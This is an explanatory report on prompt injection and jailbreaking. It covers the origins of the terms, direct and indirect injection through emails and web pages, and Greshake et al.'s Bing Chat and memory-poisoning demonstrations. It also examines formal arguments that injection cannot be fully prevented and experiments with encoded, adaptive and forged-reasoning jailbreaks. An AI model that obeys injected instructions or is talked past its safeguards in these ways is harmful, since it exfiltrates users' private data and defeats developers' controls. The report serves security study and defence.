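# How prompt injection defeats AI safeguards and exposes connected tools and training data

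## What prompt injection is and what an attacker can reach with it

Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that makes it follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. A language model takes in text and produces more text. Companies turn one into a chatbot, a search engine or an email assistant largely by giving it instructions in ordinary language, and anyone else who can add text to the input can try to do the same. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that lists common software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to such applications, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary of the list by the security company Invicti.

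The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the application can do, a point the software developer Simon Willison makes repeatedly in his collected posts, *Prompt injection* (2025). Making a translation service talk like a pirate harms nobody, but an injection into an assistant with access to someone's email can do much more harm.

### How text becomes action

Suppose a company gives an employee an assistant that reads the employee's mailbox, searches private files and sends messages. The developer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user types. It describes what the assistant is for, what it must not do, which tools it has and how to call each one. The employee's message comes next, perhaps a request to summarise the morning's mail. The application may also search the files and add the passages it finds, and it adds the output of any tool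 that runs. The model receives all of this as one continuous text, called the context window.

Most current systems put role tags into that text, markers that show which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool. Models learn in training to give these tags weight, but nothing enforces them, and models do not reliably separate instructions from material they are only supposed to process.

Willison came across a case that involved no attacker. A user asked a question-answering system built on the documentation for one of his tools, "What is the meaning of life?", and it replied in the character of a gerbil. The system worked by retrieval, searching the documentation, joining the best matches to the user's question and sending the result to a model. Because the search ranked passages by similarity, it always returned something, even on subjects the documentation didn't cover. The closest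 match was a passage of release notes containing a sample prompt that told a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil. The model followed that prompt as an instruction, although the release notes included it only as an example.

A model outputs text, so it relies on the application to take actions such as opening a mailbox. To request an action, the model writes the name of a tool and the details the tool needs, such as a search term or a recipient, in an agreed format. Code in the application detects this output, runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. A model that calls tools in a loop like this to carry out a task is called an agent.

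Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, built test applications this way. Their opening prompt described the available tools and asked the model to check whether the user's request needed any of them. For GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, the description and direct instructions were enough. For the older text-davinci-003, they used ReAct, a prompting style in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions. In both cases, the model's choice of what to write next was the only safeguard against a sentence in the context window causing the application to send an email.

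### The translator that stopped translating

The flaw is easiest to see in an application with no tools. In September 2022, Riley Goodside published a set of experiments with GPT-3, the OpenAI model that developers were then building on. The developer's part of the prompt was a one-line instruction to translate the text below from English to French. That text was an English sentence telling the model to ignore the instruction and give a taunt as its translation. GPT-3 printed the taunt instead of translating the sentence.

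Goodside then added a warning to the developer's half of the prompt that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, along with an instruction to translate it anyway. GPT-3 printed the taunt again.

The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. If a program builds a command by pasting in a visitor's input, such as a username, a visitor who types SQL instead can make the database delete its records. The standard fix is to send the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Willison at first hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture. One GPT-3 model already took its instruction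 and input through separate parameters, and injections in the input still worked. Goodside also tried presenting the text as a quoted string of data. This blocked the original injection, but another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, wrote a new one that got around it.

The AI security company Preamble had reported the flaw to OpenAI months earlier, on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, and Preamble kept the matter private until 22 September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, credits the report to Jon Cefalu, Preamble's chief executive. Willison (2025) attributes the first use of the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who asked on 13 May 2022 whether services built around GPT-3 were vulnerable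 to an equivalent of SQL injection, "like, a prompt-injection attack".

### Direct and indirect injection

Goodside's translation prompt is a direct injection, meaning that the person using the model types it. The developer is usually the one who stands to lose, because the model no longer follows their instructions. The loss is sometimes financial, as in Cefalu's example of a soft-drink company that puts an image generator on a promotional page and instructs it to stick to the company's themes. A visitor who gets past those instructions can use it as a general-purpose image generator at the company's expense.

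In an indirect injection, the attacker places the text in content that the model will read for someone else, such as a web page, document or email. The attacker may never use the application. The victim is the user, who only asked an ordinary question.

An attacker who knows only the employee's email address could use the mailbox assistant to steal company data. The attacker sends the employee an email that includes, among ordinary sentences, a passage asking the assistant to send the latest sales figures to an outside address. (Willison has used much the same scenario for years.) The next morning, the employee asks for a summary of new mail. The model writes a call to read the mailbox, and the application adds the messages, including the attacker's, to the context window. If the model follows the planted passage, it next writes a call to search the files. The application runs the search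 because the employee is allowed to see those files, and the figures enter the context window. The model then writes another call, which sends the figures to the outside address. Security engineers call this last step exfiltration, the sending of private data to a place the attacker can read.

The assistant had permission to make every call, and no password leaked. Security engineers call such an assistant a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges by someone who lacks them. The attack can still fail if the model ignores the passage, the search finds nothing, or the application asks the employee before it sends anything.

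Greshake and colleagues named indirect injection in February 2023 and were the first to work through what it makes possible. They observed that until then, people had mostly attacked their own sessions. The researchers' test applications could search the web, fetch pages, read and send email, look up an address book and keep notes between sessions. All the tools delivered prepared content, and none could reach a real system. In one trial, an email carried instructions that made the assistant look through the address book and send the same email on, which spread the injection to any model that read the recipients' mail. In another, the injected instructions made the assistant save them in its notes. After the researchers reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to consult the notes, and then it followed the injected instructions again.

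They also attacked a public product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let it read whatever page the user had open, and the researchers hid their text in parts of a page that visitors do not see. In one injection, they told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but did not say how. In a test session, the chatbot moved from tomorrow's weather to the user's plans and then their job. When it learned that the user was a journalist, it asked about pen names. Later it pressed the user to follow a link that contained the name.

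At the time, Bing Chat ended a conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak. The same sort of text got through in a web page because the filter checked only what users typed.

The paper presents these demonstrations as qualitative examples. They show that such attacks were possible on the systems of early 2023, but not how often an attempt would succeed. Injections hidden in the comments of a software package could alter the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and was considerably weaker in larger programs.

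Greshake and colleagues describe one route that falls between direct and indirect injection. A website can secretly add text to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor then pastes it all into a chatbot. The user delivers the injection, as in a direct attack, but the attacker wrote it and it harms the user, so it makes more sense to count it as indirect.

### Whether a jailbreak is a prompt injection

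A jailbreak is a prompt that a user uses to get a model to produce something its safety training or rules forbid, such as directions for making a weapon. Many people use the word interchangeably with "prompt injection", and specialists disagree about whether they should.

Willison has argued since March 2024 that prompt injection and jailbreaking should be kept separate. By his test, prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text. A user who asks a bare model for a napalm recipe is not performing prompt injection, because nothing has been combined. The distinction matters to him because a jailbreak commonly leads to an embarrassing screenshot, whereas an injected email can expose people's private correspondence. A company that buys a filter trained on known jailbreaks may find that it stops the napalm request but lets through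 a polite instruction to forward the sales figures, which contains nothing forbidden and is a problem only because the wrong person wrote it.

OWASP defines prompt injection much more broadly. Its 2025 list, as summarised in Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*, counts any user input that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which includes jailbreaking. The security vendor Pillar Security points out that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies jailbreaking the same way. Pillar sees some logic in this, since both attacks work through crafted input, but thinks it hides differences that matter when choosing a defence.

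*Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2024) takes a third position, that injection is a method and jailbreaking is one of the goals a person might pursue with it. Even people who teach the subject have changed their views. Sander Schulhoff writes on the site Learn Prompting that he gave up an earlier view after a public exchange involving Goodside, Willison and Greshake.

Willison's test seems more useful for anyone trying to protect a mailbox, because it identifies the attacks that turn an application against its own user. But Willison admits that it doesn't cleanly separate prompt injection from jailbreaking. Many products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, as ChatGPT's image generator did with a long list of restrictions. A user who persuades the model to ignore such a rule both overrides the developer's instructions and obtains forbidden output. Jailbreaking techniques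 can also break the filters that developers use against injection.

This report therefore uses "jailbreak" for what a user gets out of the model and "prompt injection" for any text that overrides what the developer or user authorised. Some attacks are both. The attacker's email to the mailbox assistant is an injection but not necessarily a jailbreak, since the assistant forwards files every day. Sources that adopt OWASP's definition will tend to count all of these together, so their figures are not comparable with figures for injection in the narrower sense.

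### Safeguards, integrations and data

An attacker may target the model's safeguards, its integrations or the data it can reach. Safeguards are the developer's means of stopping forbidden output or actions: refusals trained into the model, rules in the system prompt, or separate filters on input or output. Integrations are the services and data stores connected to the model, such as the employee's mailbox and files. An attacker who reaches an integration can act as well as read, for instance by deleting messages or sending them in the employee's name. Attackers often go through these targets in sequence. In the mailbox example, the email has to get past any rule against obeying strangers before the attacker can use the file search to reach the data.

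The word "data" covers at least four things that are held in different places. The security company Bugcrowd describes OWASP's category for sensitive information disclosure as covering private data, other users' context and training data. Grouping them is reasonable for a checklist of harms, but less helpful for working out how a particular leak happened.

| Kind of data | Where it sits | In the mailbox example |
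|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | In the model's weights, so far as the model has memorised it | Public web pages from before the company bought the assistant |
| Fine-tuning data | Also in the weights | Old support emails, if the company trained the model further on them |
| Retrieved documents | In a mailbox or file store, and in the context window once a search or tool returns them | The sales figures |
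| Hidden context | In the context window, out of the user's sight | The system prompt and the descriptions of the tools |

Pretraining data is the very large body of text, much of it from the web, from which a model first learns. The weights are the numbers that result from this learning. They are not a copy of the text, but a model can store some passages well enough to reproduce them, which is called memorisation. Recovering these passages by prompting is called extraction. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller collection of text, often a single company's. Passages from that collection can be memorised too, and they are more likely to be confidential.

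A search or a tool puts retrieved documents in the context window for a particular user and request. They don't enter the model's weights unless somebody later trains on them, so they are easier to protect than memorised training data. The application can check an employee's permissions before it fetches a file, and it can't fetch a file that the employee has deleted from the store. Permission checks and deletion don't protect a memorised passage, because the same weights serve every user.

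Hidden context was the first kind of information to leak through prompt injection. In the 2022 post that proposed the name, Willison got GPT-3 to print the developer's part of a translation prompt. That same month, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and a user got it to reveal its instructions, which were to be positive about remote work and to say "we". OWASP's 2025 list covered leaks of the system prompt. According to Invicti, the 2026 list widens the category to everything the application gives the model and keeps from the user, including tool descriptions and policy text retrieved at run time. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover all of it. A leaked tool description also helps an attacker with the next attempt, because it shows which calls the assistant can make.

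The output alone seldom shows which kind of data has leaked. If the mailbox assistant gives a stranger's phone number, the number may have come from an email or from a web page that the model memorised, or the model may have made it up. To show that it came from the weights, a researcher has to find it in the training data and rule out the context window. Testing for a leak from the mailbox is easier, because the researcher can plant a number there that exists nowhere else and check whether the assistant outputs it.

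## Formal arguments about whether prompt injection can be prevented

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection and at first hoped that it would have a similar fix. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection will probably never have such a fix. The article is for professionals who know SQL injection well and tend to assume that prompt injection works the same way. Over the following year, several groups of researchers tried to turn such arguments into theorems.

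### The comparison with SQL injection

The standard fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the input to the database separately. If a visitor types a deletion command into the username box, the database searches for a user with that name, finds nobody and deletes nothing. This works even for inputs nobody has thought of yet.

A language model doesn't have the hard boundary between instructions and data that a database has. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the developer's instructions and whatever a stranger wrote. David C describes a recruitment tool that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the tool to approve it. Developers can make this trick less likely to work by training the model to favour their own instructions or by marking the CV as data, but neither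 method creates a hard boundary.

The hijacked mailbox assistant was a confused deputy, which programmers can usually repair. For example, if people can trick a print server into printing files they aren't allowed to read, its programmers can make it check their permissions first. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because no such repair exists for them, and advises organisations to limit the damage instead. One rule suggested in an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista is that a model should drop to a person's privileges when it reads that person's text. The mailbox assistant would then lose access to the company's files as soon as it opened a stranger's email.

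OpenAI has similarly written that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan think that resisting it "requires fundamental advances in AI science" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026).

Still, David C's argument is not a proof. The term "next-token prediction" describes what a model outputs but not much about how it computes that output. A network with no built-in distinction between commands and data might learn one, but no one has established whether it could learn one that never fails.

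In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that prevention can't be guaranteed if trusted and untrusted text reach the model in a single stream and the system distinguishes them only by their content and the model's own computation. According to their theorem, an attacker can then write some text that the model will treat as a command. They only sketch a proof, arguing that any learned rule is a judgement about text, and the attacker controls the text. The argument is plausible for any useful model, but it doesn't show that every learned rule can be exploited. A model that treated everything as data would never mistake an attacker's text for a command, although it would also be useless. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can reduce the number of successful attacks, even if it can't guarantee that none succeed.

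### Telling trusted text from untrusted text

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) attempt a fuller proof in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. It uses the same conversion for all text, so the word "send" gets the same embedding in the system prompt as in an attacker's email. Later layers combine information from different tokens, so the model's internal representation of a word also reflects its context. Pant and colleagues ask how reliably anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text using these representations alone.

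If the two sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

P = (1 − TV) / 2

where TV is the total variation distance between the representations that trusted text produces and those that untrusted text produces. To calculate it, take each possible representation, find the difference between its probabilities under the two sources, ignore the sign, add up all the differences and halve the total. The result is 0 if the two sources produce the same representations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. The best strategy is to guess whichever source produces a given representation more often. This goes wrong only where the two overlap. If TV is 0.98, the overlap is 0.02 and the error is half of that, 0.01, or one mistake in a hundred.

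The formula is standard statistics, so the argument depends on whether TV is below 1. TV must be below 1 for embeddings, because instructions and emails share most of their ordinary words. But there would be no reason for a defence to judge a word without its context. Pant and colleagues assume that the later representations, which reflect context, also overlap. They argue that without an overlap, the model couldn't process user text in the same space as instructions. That doesn't follow, because letters on white paper and blue paper can carry the same words and still be easy to tell apart. Pant and colleagues also took measurements on one small model, but these average over whole sequences, so they can't show whether the representations of individual words overlap.

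Even if the overlap exists, a 1% error rate wouldn't mean that 1% of attacks succeed. More could succeed, because the formula averages over typical text, whereas an attacker can search for text that the model is likely to misjudge. Pant and colleagues allow for this with a second formula, in which the attacker chooses text to make the distance as small as possible. Fewer could also succeed, because a model that mistakes the source of a sentence won't necessarily do what the sentence says.

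The main theorem concerns a security property that Pant and colleagues call Semantic-Faithful Control. It requires that if two untrusted inputs mean the same thing, the model is exactly as likely to refuse, call a tool or write to its memory in response to either one. Real models violate this requirement. For example, adding a string of meaningless characters to a forbidden request can change a refusal into compliance.

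The property deliberately lets behaviour depend on what the untrusted text means, so that a model can refuse harmful requests and answer others. A model that obeyed every command it found in an email, however phrased or encoded, would therefore satisfy the property, while a model whose chance of obeying was one in a billion in English and two in a billion in French would violate it. The property measures consistency, and a proof that models can't be perfectly consistent doesn't establish Pant and colleagues' corollary that prompt injection is unpreventable.

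A separate problem with the proof is that its last step doesn't follow. People can express the same meaning in endless ways, and training covers only some of them, so training on examples can't by itself guarantee good behaviour on the rest. That doesn't establish the proof's conclusion, which is that the model does behave differently on some phrasing outside the training set. Similarly, a calculator tested on a thousand sums may well get every other sum right, even though the tests don't prove it.

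### Filters placed around the model

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a filter that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They consider three properties that a developer might want:

- The filter is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that after filtering every prompt is safe.

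No filter can have all three properties if danger varies smoothly from prompt to prompt and the prompts form a connected space, roughly one without gaps. The proof was checked by computer in Lean, a language for formal mathematics.

A line from 0 to 1 can illustrate the argument. Each point is a prompt, its position is its danger score, and a prompt is safe if it scores below 0.5. The filter must leave safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999. Because the filter is continuous, it can't jump at 0.5, so it must leave the prompt there unchanged too. That prompt isn't safe, so the filter lets an unsafe prompt through and isn't complete.

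This failure can be very small. Suppose the filter folds the upper half of the line onto the lower half, sending 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.9 to 0.1. This filter is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and makes every prompt above 0.5 safe. Only the prompt at exactly 0.5 remains at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that this is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless, such as a polite refusal. They also prove a stronger theorem, in which a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but it applies only if danger rises faster in some direction than the filter can reduce it, a condition the folding filter doesn't meet.

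Many real filters either pass a prompt or block it, rather than rewriting it gradually. On the line, such a filter could leave everything below 0.5 alone and send everything else to 0, which stands for a refusal. It leaves every safe prompt unchanged and blocks every unsafe one. The theorem doesn't apply to this filter because its output jumps at 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues use the same filter to show that their proof needs continuity, and they list blocklists and yes-or-no classifiers among the defences that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't cover training the model differently, filtering its output or asking a person to review its actions.

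A simulation tested filters on a map of how dangerously GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, responded to different prompts. Of the map's 82 filled-in squares, 66 were unsafe. A filter that could move a prompt up to eight steps across the map left none of them unsafe. That filter also jumps, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. But moving a prompt across a map is much easier than rewriting a real one, so the simulation is weak evidence of how well a working filter would perform.

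Real prompts are also discrete strings of tokens, with nothing in between. Bhatt and colleagues respond that a smooth surface can always be drawn through the scores of real prompts. The theorem then applies to the surface, but the point it leaves at the threshold may not correspond to any real prompt. They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts that doesn't need smoothness. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes everything else safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. When it changes an unsafe prompt into a safe one, the model receives the same input as if the user had typed the safe prompt. A filter that refuses unsafe prompts merges them by design. The main drawback is that any system looking for attacks has to read prompts before the filter merges them.

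The blocking filter on the line can read the danger score directly, but a real filter has to work it out from the text. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can do this. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to make but slow to open. An attacker hides a harmful request inside the puzzle. The model runs for long enough to open it, but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

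The proof requires that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely assume but haven't proved. It also uses a model that Ball and colleagues built for the proof, whose behaviour they call contrived. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that does as much computing as the model it protects, although they point out that developers would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. It also doesn't show that any product has this weakness. They still regard the result as a warning, because attackers have sometimes found practical uses for flaws that cryptographers first thought artificial.

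### Claims that a model cannot check

The arguments so far have treated prompt injection as a failure to separate commands from data. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that even perfect separation wouldn't be enough. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email clearly came from outside, and the sentence about approval is clearly a statement, but the agent still needs to know whether it's true. An agent that ignored every such statement would also ignore real approvals.

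One theorem compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In the first, a refund has really been approved and the agent should pay it. In the second, an attacker has invented the approval. Because the agent has the same information in both, it pays with the same probability, p. Its chance of making a mistake is 1 − p in the first situation and p in the second, and these always add up to 1, however intelligent the model is. For example, an agent that pays 10% of the time falls for 10% of the false claims and turns down 90% of the true ones.

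The theorem applies only where such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim that every deployment has one. If the agent can ask the department head or check a signed approval, the two situations no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but they argue this informally. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* similarly compares detecting a well-developed attack to detecting a lie.

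This puts Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian at odds with Bhattarai and Vu, who want a hard boundary between commands and data. Such a boundary would barely limit an agent that only summarises email, because it never has to act on a stranger's claim, but it would hinder an agent that processes refunds, which has to act on such claims routinely. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as prompt injection, since a forged approval could fool a human clerk too, and most people would call that fraud.

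### Designs that escape the theorems

Developers can avoid some of these limits by checking what a system does instead of what it writes. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a guard that reads a model's output and must block everything forbidden and pass everything else. If the model can produce any text, a perfect guard exists only if the policy is decidable, meaning a program can always determine whether a text breaks it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file is not, because no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will do so. A monitor that watches the program run can still enforce the ban perfectly by stopping it just before the first deletion, provided that the monitor sees every action and can block it. A fixed limit on output length also makes a perfect guard possible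 in principle, though the theorem gives no general way to build one.

Bhattarai and Vu prove something similar for agents. If a conventional program outside the model correctly checks every proposed action against fixed rules, nothing the model writes can cause an action that the rules forbid. The result is nearly true by definition, but it moves the problem from the model to the rules, which people can inspect. The rules may still allow too much. If they let the mailbox assistant send sales figures to outside addresses, an attacker can get the figures.

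Pant and colleagues exempt systems that make tool-use decisions outside the model, and models that process trusted and untrusted text separately or structurally prevent untrusted text from influencing certain decisions. Some researchers are trying to build source labels into the model itself. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes a model that labels each token with its source before the first layer. An attacker can't forge the label by writing text. But the model learns from examples to disregard text labelled untrusted, so its designers can't guarantee that it always will.

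*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that one defence works for agents that settle on a plan before reading anything untrusted. When the agent first reads untrusted text, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. If the monitor waited until the agent had read a stranger's email and then a secret, an injection could send the secret before the agent lost its ability to send messages.

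To state the theorem, Dongol defines a leak by comparing the agent with an imaginary version that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if attackers can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary version. An injection that obtains a password reset code is therefore a leak, but one that obtains the user's calendar is not, because an ordinary meeting request would have obtained it too. The traditional standard, noninterference, would require that nothing an attacker receives depend on the user's private data, which is too strict for a calendar assistant whose job is to tell people when the user is free.

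The guarantee assumes that each injection can trigger only one tool call, that the moment the model follows it doesn't depend on the user's secrets, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an injection that deletes the user's files. The defence also limits what the agent can do, since an agent that gives up its ability to send messages can't answer the email it has just read. The guarantee doesn't cover the mailbox assistant from the previous section, because its model chooses each call as it goes along instead of following a fixed plan.

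Even noninterference is achievable for some systems. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a security label. One version of its computer-checked noninterference theorem holds when the attacker chooses all the untrusted input.

### Why impossibility says nothing about attack rates

Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce any text, every guard for an undecidable policy misjudges infinitely many outputs. These mistakes can still be rare in practice, because people may never encounter those outputs. For any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. In principle, the guard could work from a finite list of outputs that accounts for nearly all use, passing the permitted ones and blocking everything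 else. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to make this list.

Attackers change the calculation because they search for the mistakes. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use of a system is at least the chance that the user is an attacker, multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds and by the smallest loss from a success. The theorems don't give values for these quantities, but if, for example, one use in 10,000 is an attack, one attack in 100 succeeds and each success costs at least $50,000, the expected loss is at least five cents per use.

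The success rate can vary widely even for a single system. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, using emails meant to make it send a message the user hadn't authorised. Fixed emails succeeded in 0.67% of cases. When a second copy of the same model wrote the emails and revised them after each failure, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. It had three independent attempts at each scenario, with up to 15 rounds per attempt. The assistant's system prompt told it to act without asking the user for confirmation, which probably made the attacks easier.

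## Experiments on how injected text overrides a model's safeguards

The theorems don't establish how often a real model fails or what happens inside it when it does. Researchers have studied both by attacking models. Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, but the experiments on role tags apply equally to an injection that arrives by email.

### Two ways that refusal training can fail

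Pretraining only teaches a model to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, usually with feedback on its answers from people or another AI model. This makes the model tend to refuse those requests, but it doesn't reliably remove the knowledge the model would use in a harmful answer.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for the jailbreaks then spreading on social media. One, which they called competing objectives, is that a model learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes safety conflict with the other two goals. For example, the prompt might include a harmless-looking instruction to begin the answer with an agreeable phrase. Once the model does so, it is unlikely to refuse, because text that opens with agreement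 seldom continues with a refusal. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers, so the effect depended on the wording of the opening and not just on the presence of an extra instruction.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation, in which a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 had learned to read Base64, a standard way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Their safety training probably included no requests in that form, and both models answered encoded requests of a kind they refused in English.

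Wei and colleagues tested attacks built on these two ideas with 32 harmful requests taken or closely adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own models. They added 317 new requests that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked plainly. The attacks succeeded on all 32 of the developers' requests and on more than 96% of the whole set. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, even if it was inaccurate, so the figures measure how often refusals failed, not how much harm the answers could do.

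These results show that the two ideas are good guides to building attacks. They are weaker evidence about why the attacks work, because Wei and colleagues could see only what the models wrote, not how they produced it. They also predicted that larger models wouldn't solve the problem, because scale doesn't resolve conflicts between goals and can widen the gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers.

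### What has changed since 2023

Simple encodings no longer work well against most leading models. *aiXamine* (August 2026) scores the resistance of somewhat older models from 0 to 100. The table gives its scores for encoded requests and for PAIR, an adaptive attack in which a second model rewrites the request after each failure.

| Model | Encoded requests | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 5 |
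| Gemini 3 | 96.2 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Claude 4.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99 |

Five of these six models score above 96 on encoded requests, but their scores against PAIR range from 20 to 99. Developers can add encoded requests to the safety training once they know about them, but it is harder to prepare for an attacker who revises a prompt after every refusal to find what the training missed.

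In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most of the attacks. A version covering only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), found that most of the successful attacks were adaptive and that fixed disguises had almost stopped working.

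This doesn't rule out mismatched generalisation, since the gaps may have moved. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence that a model that has learned to resist several techniques one at a time can still fail when an attacker combines them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines both of the 2023 explanations according to the kinds of language a model is trained on, but still treats them as a hypothesis.

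The prediction about scale has held up fairly well. In *State of Jailbreaks* (December 2025), Davies compared models' scores on capability benchmarks with their resistance to jailbreaks and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attributes the improvements in resistance to the engineering effort companies put into safeguards.

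### How a model tells who is speaking

Developers rely on role tags to mark how much authority a piece of text has. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as commands. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated whether models recognise these roles. A model that ignores a command in a web page may have recognised that the text came from a web page, or it may have recognised a familiar type of attack. Only recognising the source would also protect it against new types of attack.

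Ye and colleagues trained role probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal representation of a token and estimate which of five roles the token belongs to: system, user, tool, the model's final answer, or its reasoning. (Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a separate tag marks it.)

Ye and colleagues trained the probes on passages of ordinary web text, placing a copy of each passage under each of the five tags. Because all five copies contain the same words, a probe can tell them apart only by how the tag changes the model's representations. Conversations would have made poor training material because the text under a user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe could score well by recognising questions and requests without detecting the tag.

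They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening, as processed by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and inspect its internals. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the final answers. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under user tags, the reasoning scored 85% again, and its probability of being user text was only 2%.

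The probes had learned from tags alone, yet they also responded to style. In gpt-oss-20b, text that sounds like reasoning apparently leaves much the same internal trace as text tagged as reasoning, and when style and tag conflict, the style leaves the stronger trace. The same happened with other roles. Across 200 real conversations and four open-weight models, text written by users still scored between 76% and 88% as user text when the researchers tagged it as tool output. The mailbox assistant faces this situation when a stranger's email arrives as tool output but reads like a request from the employee.

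A token's position also matters, at least for the system role. The further a token is from the start of the text, the less it registers as part of the system prompt, and inserting extra system tags made no difference. This may explain an earlier finding that system prompts lose priority as they get longer, which is a problem for developers who put their safety rules in them.

Pant and colleagues' inseparability argument assumed that trusted and untrusted text overlap in a model's later representations, and the probes give that assumption some support. But the argument requires that no classifier can separate the two kinds of text, and the probes show only that a simple classifier confuses them.

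### From role confusion to successful attacks

Ye and colleagues' attack adds text to a user's message or a web page that imitates the model's own reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. They tested it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. Without the added text, the models complied with at most 4% of requests, even when the requests used standard jailbreaks. The attack raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer to above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models. Each attempt used a single message, which was not revised if it failed. *aiXamine* gives OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model a score of 72 against PAIR, another attack, so a model's resistance to one attack does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

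The style of the forged argument mattered much more than its quality. Plausible justifications succeeded 63% of the time and absurd ones 60%, which is hard to explain if the models were evaluating the argument as they would one from another source. But when another model rewrote each forgery to keep the argument and remove phrasing typical of the target's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

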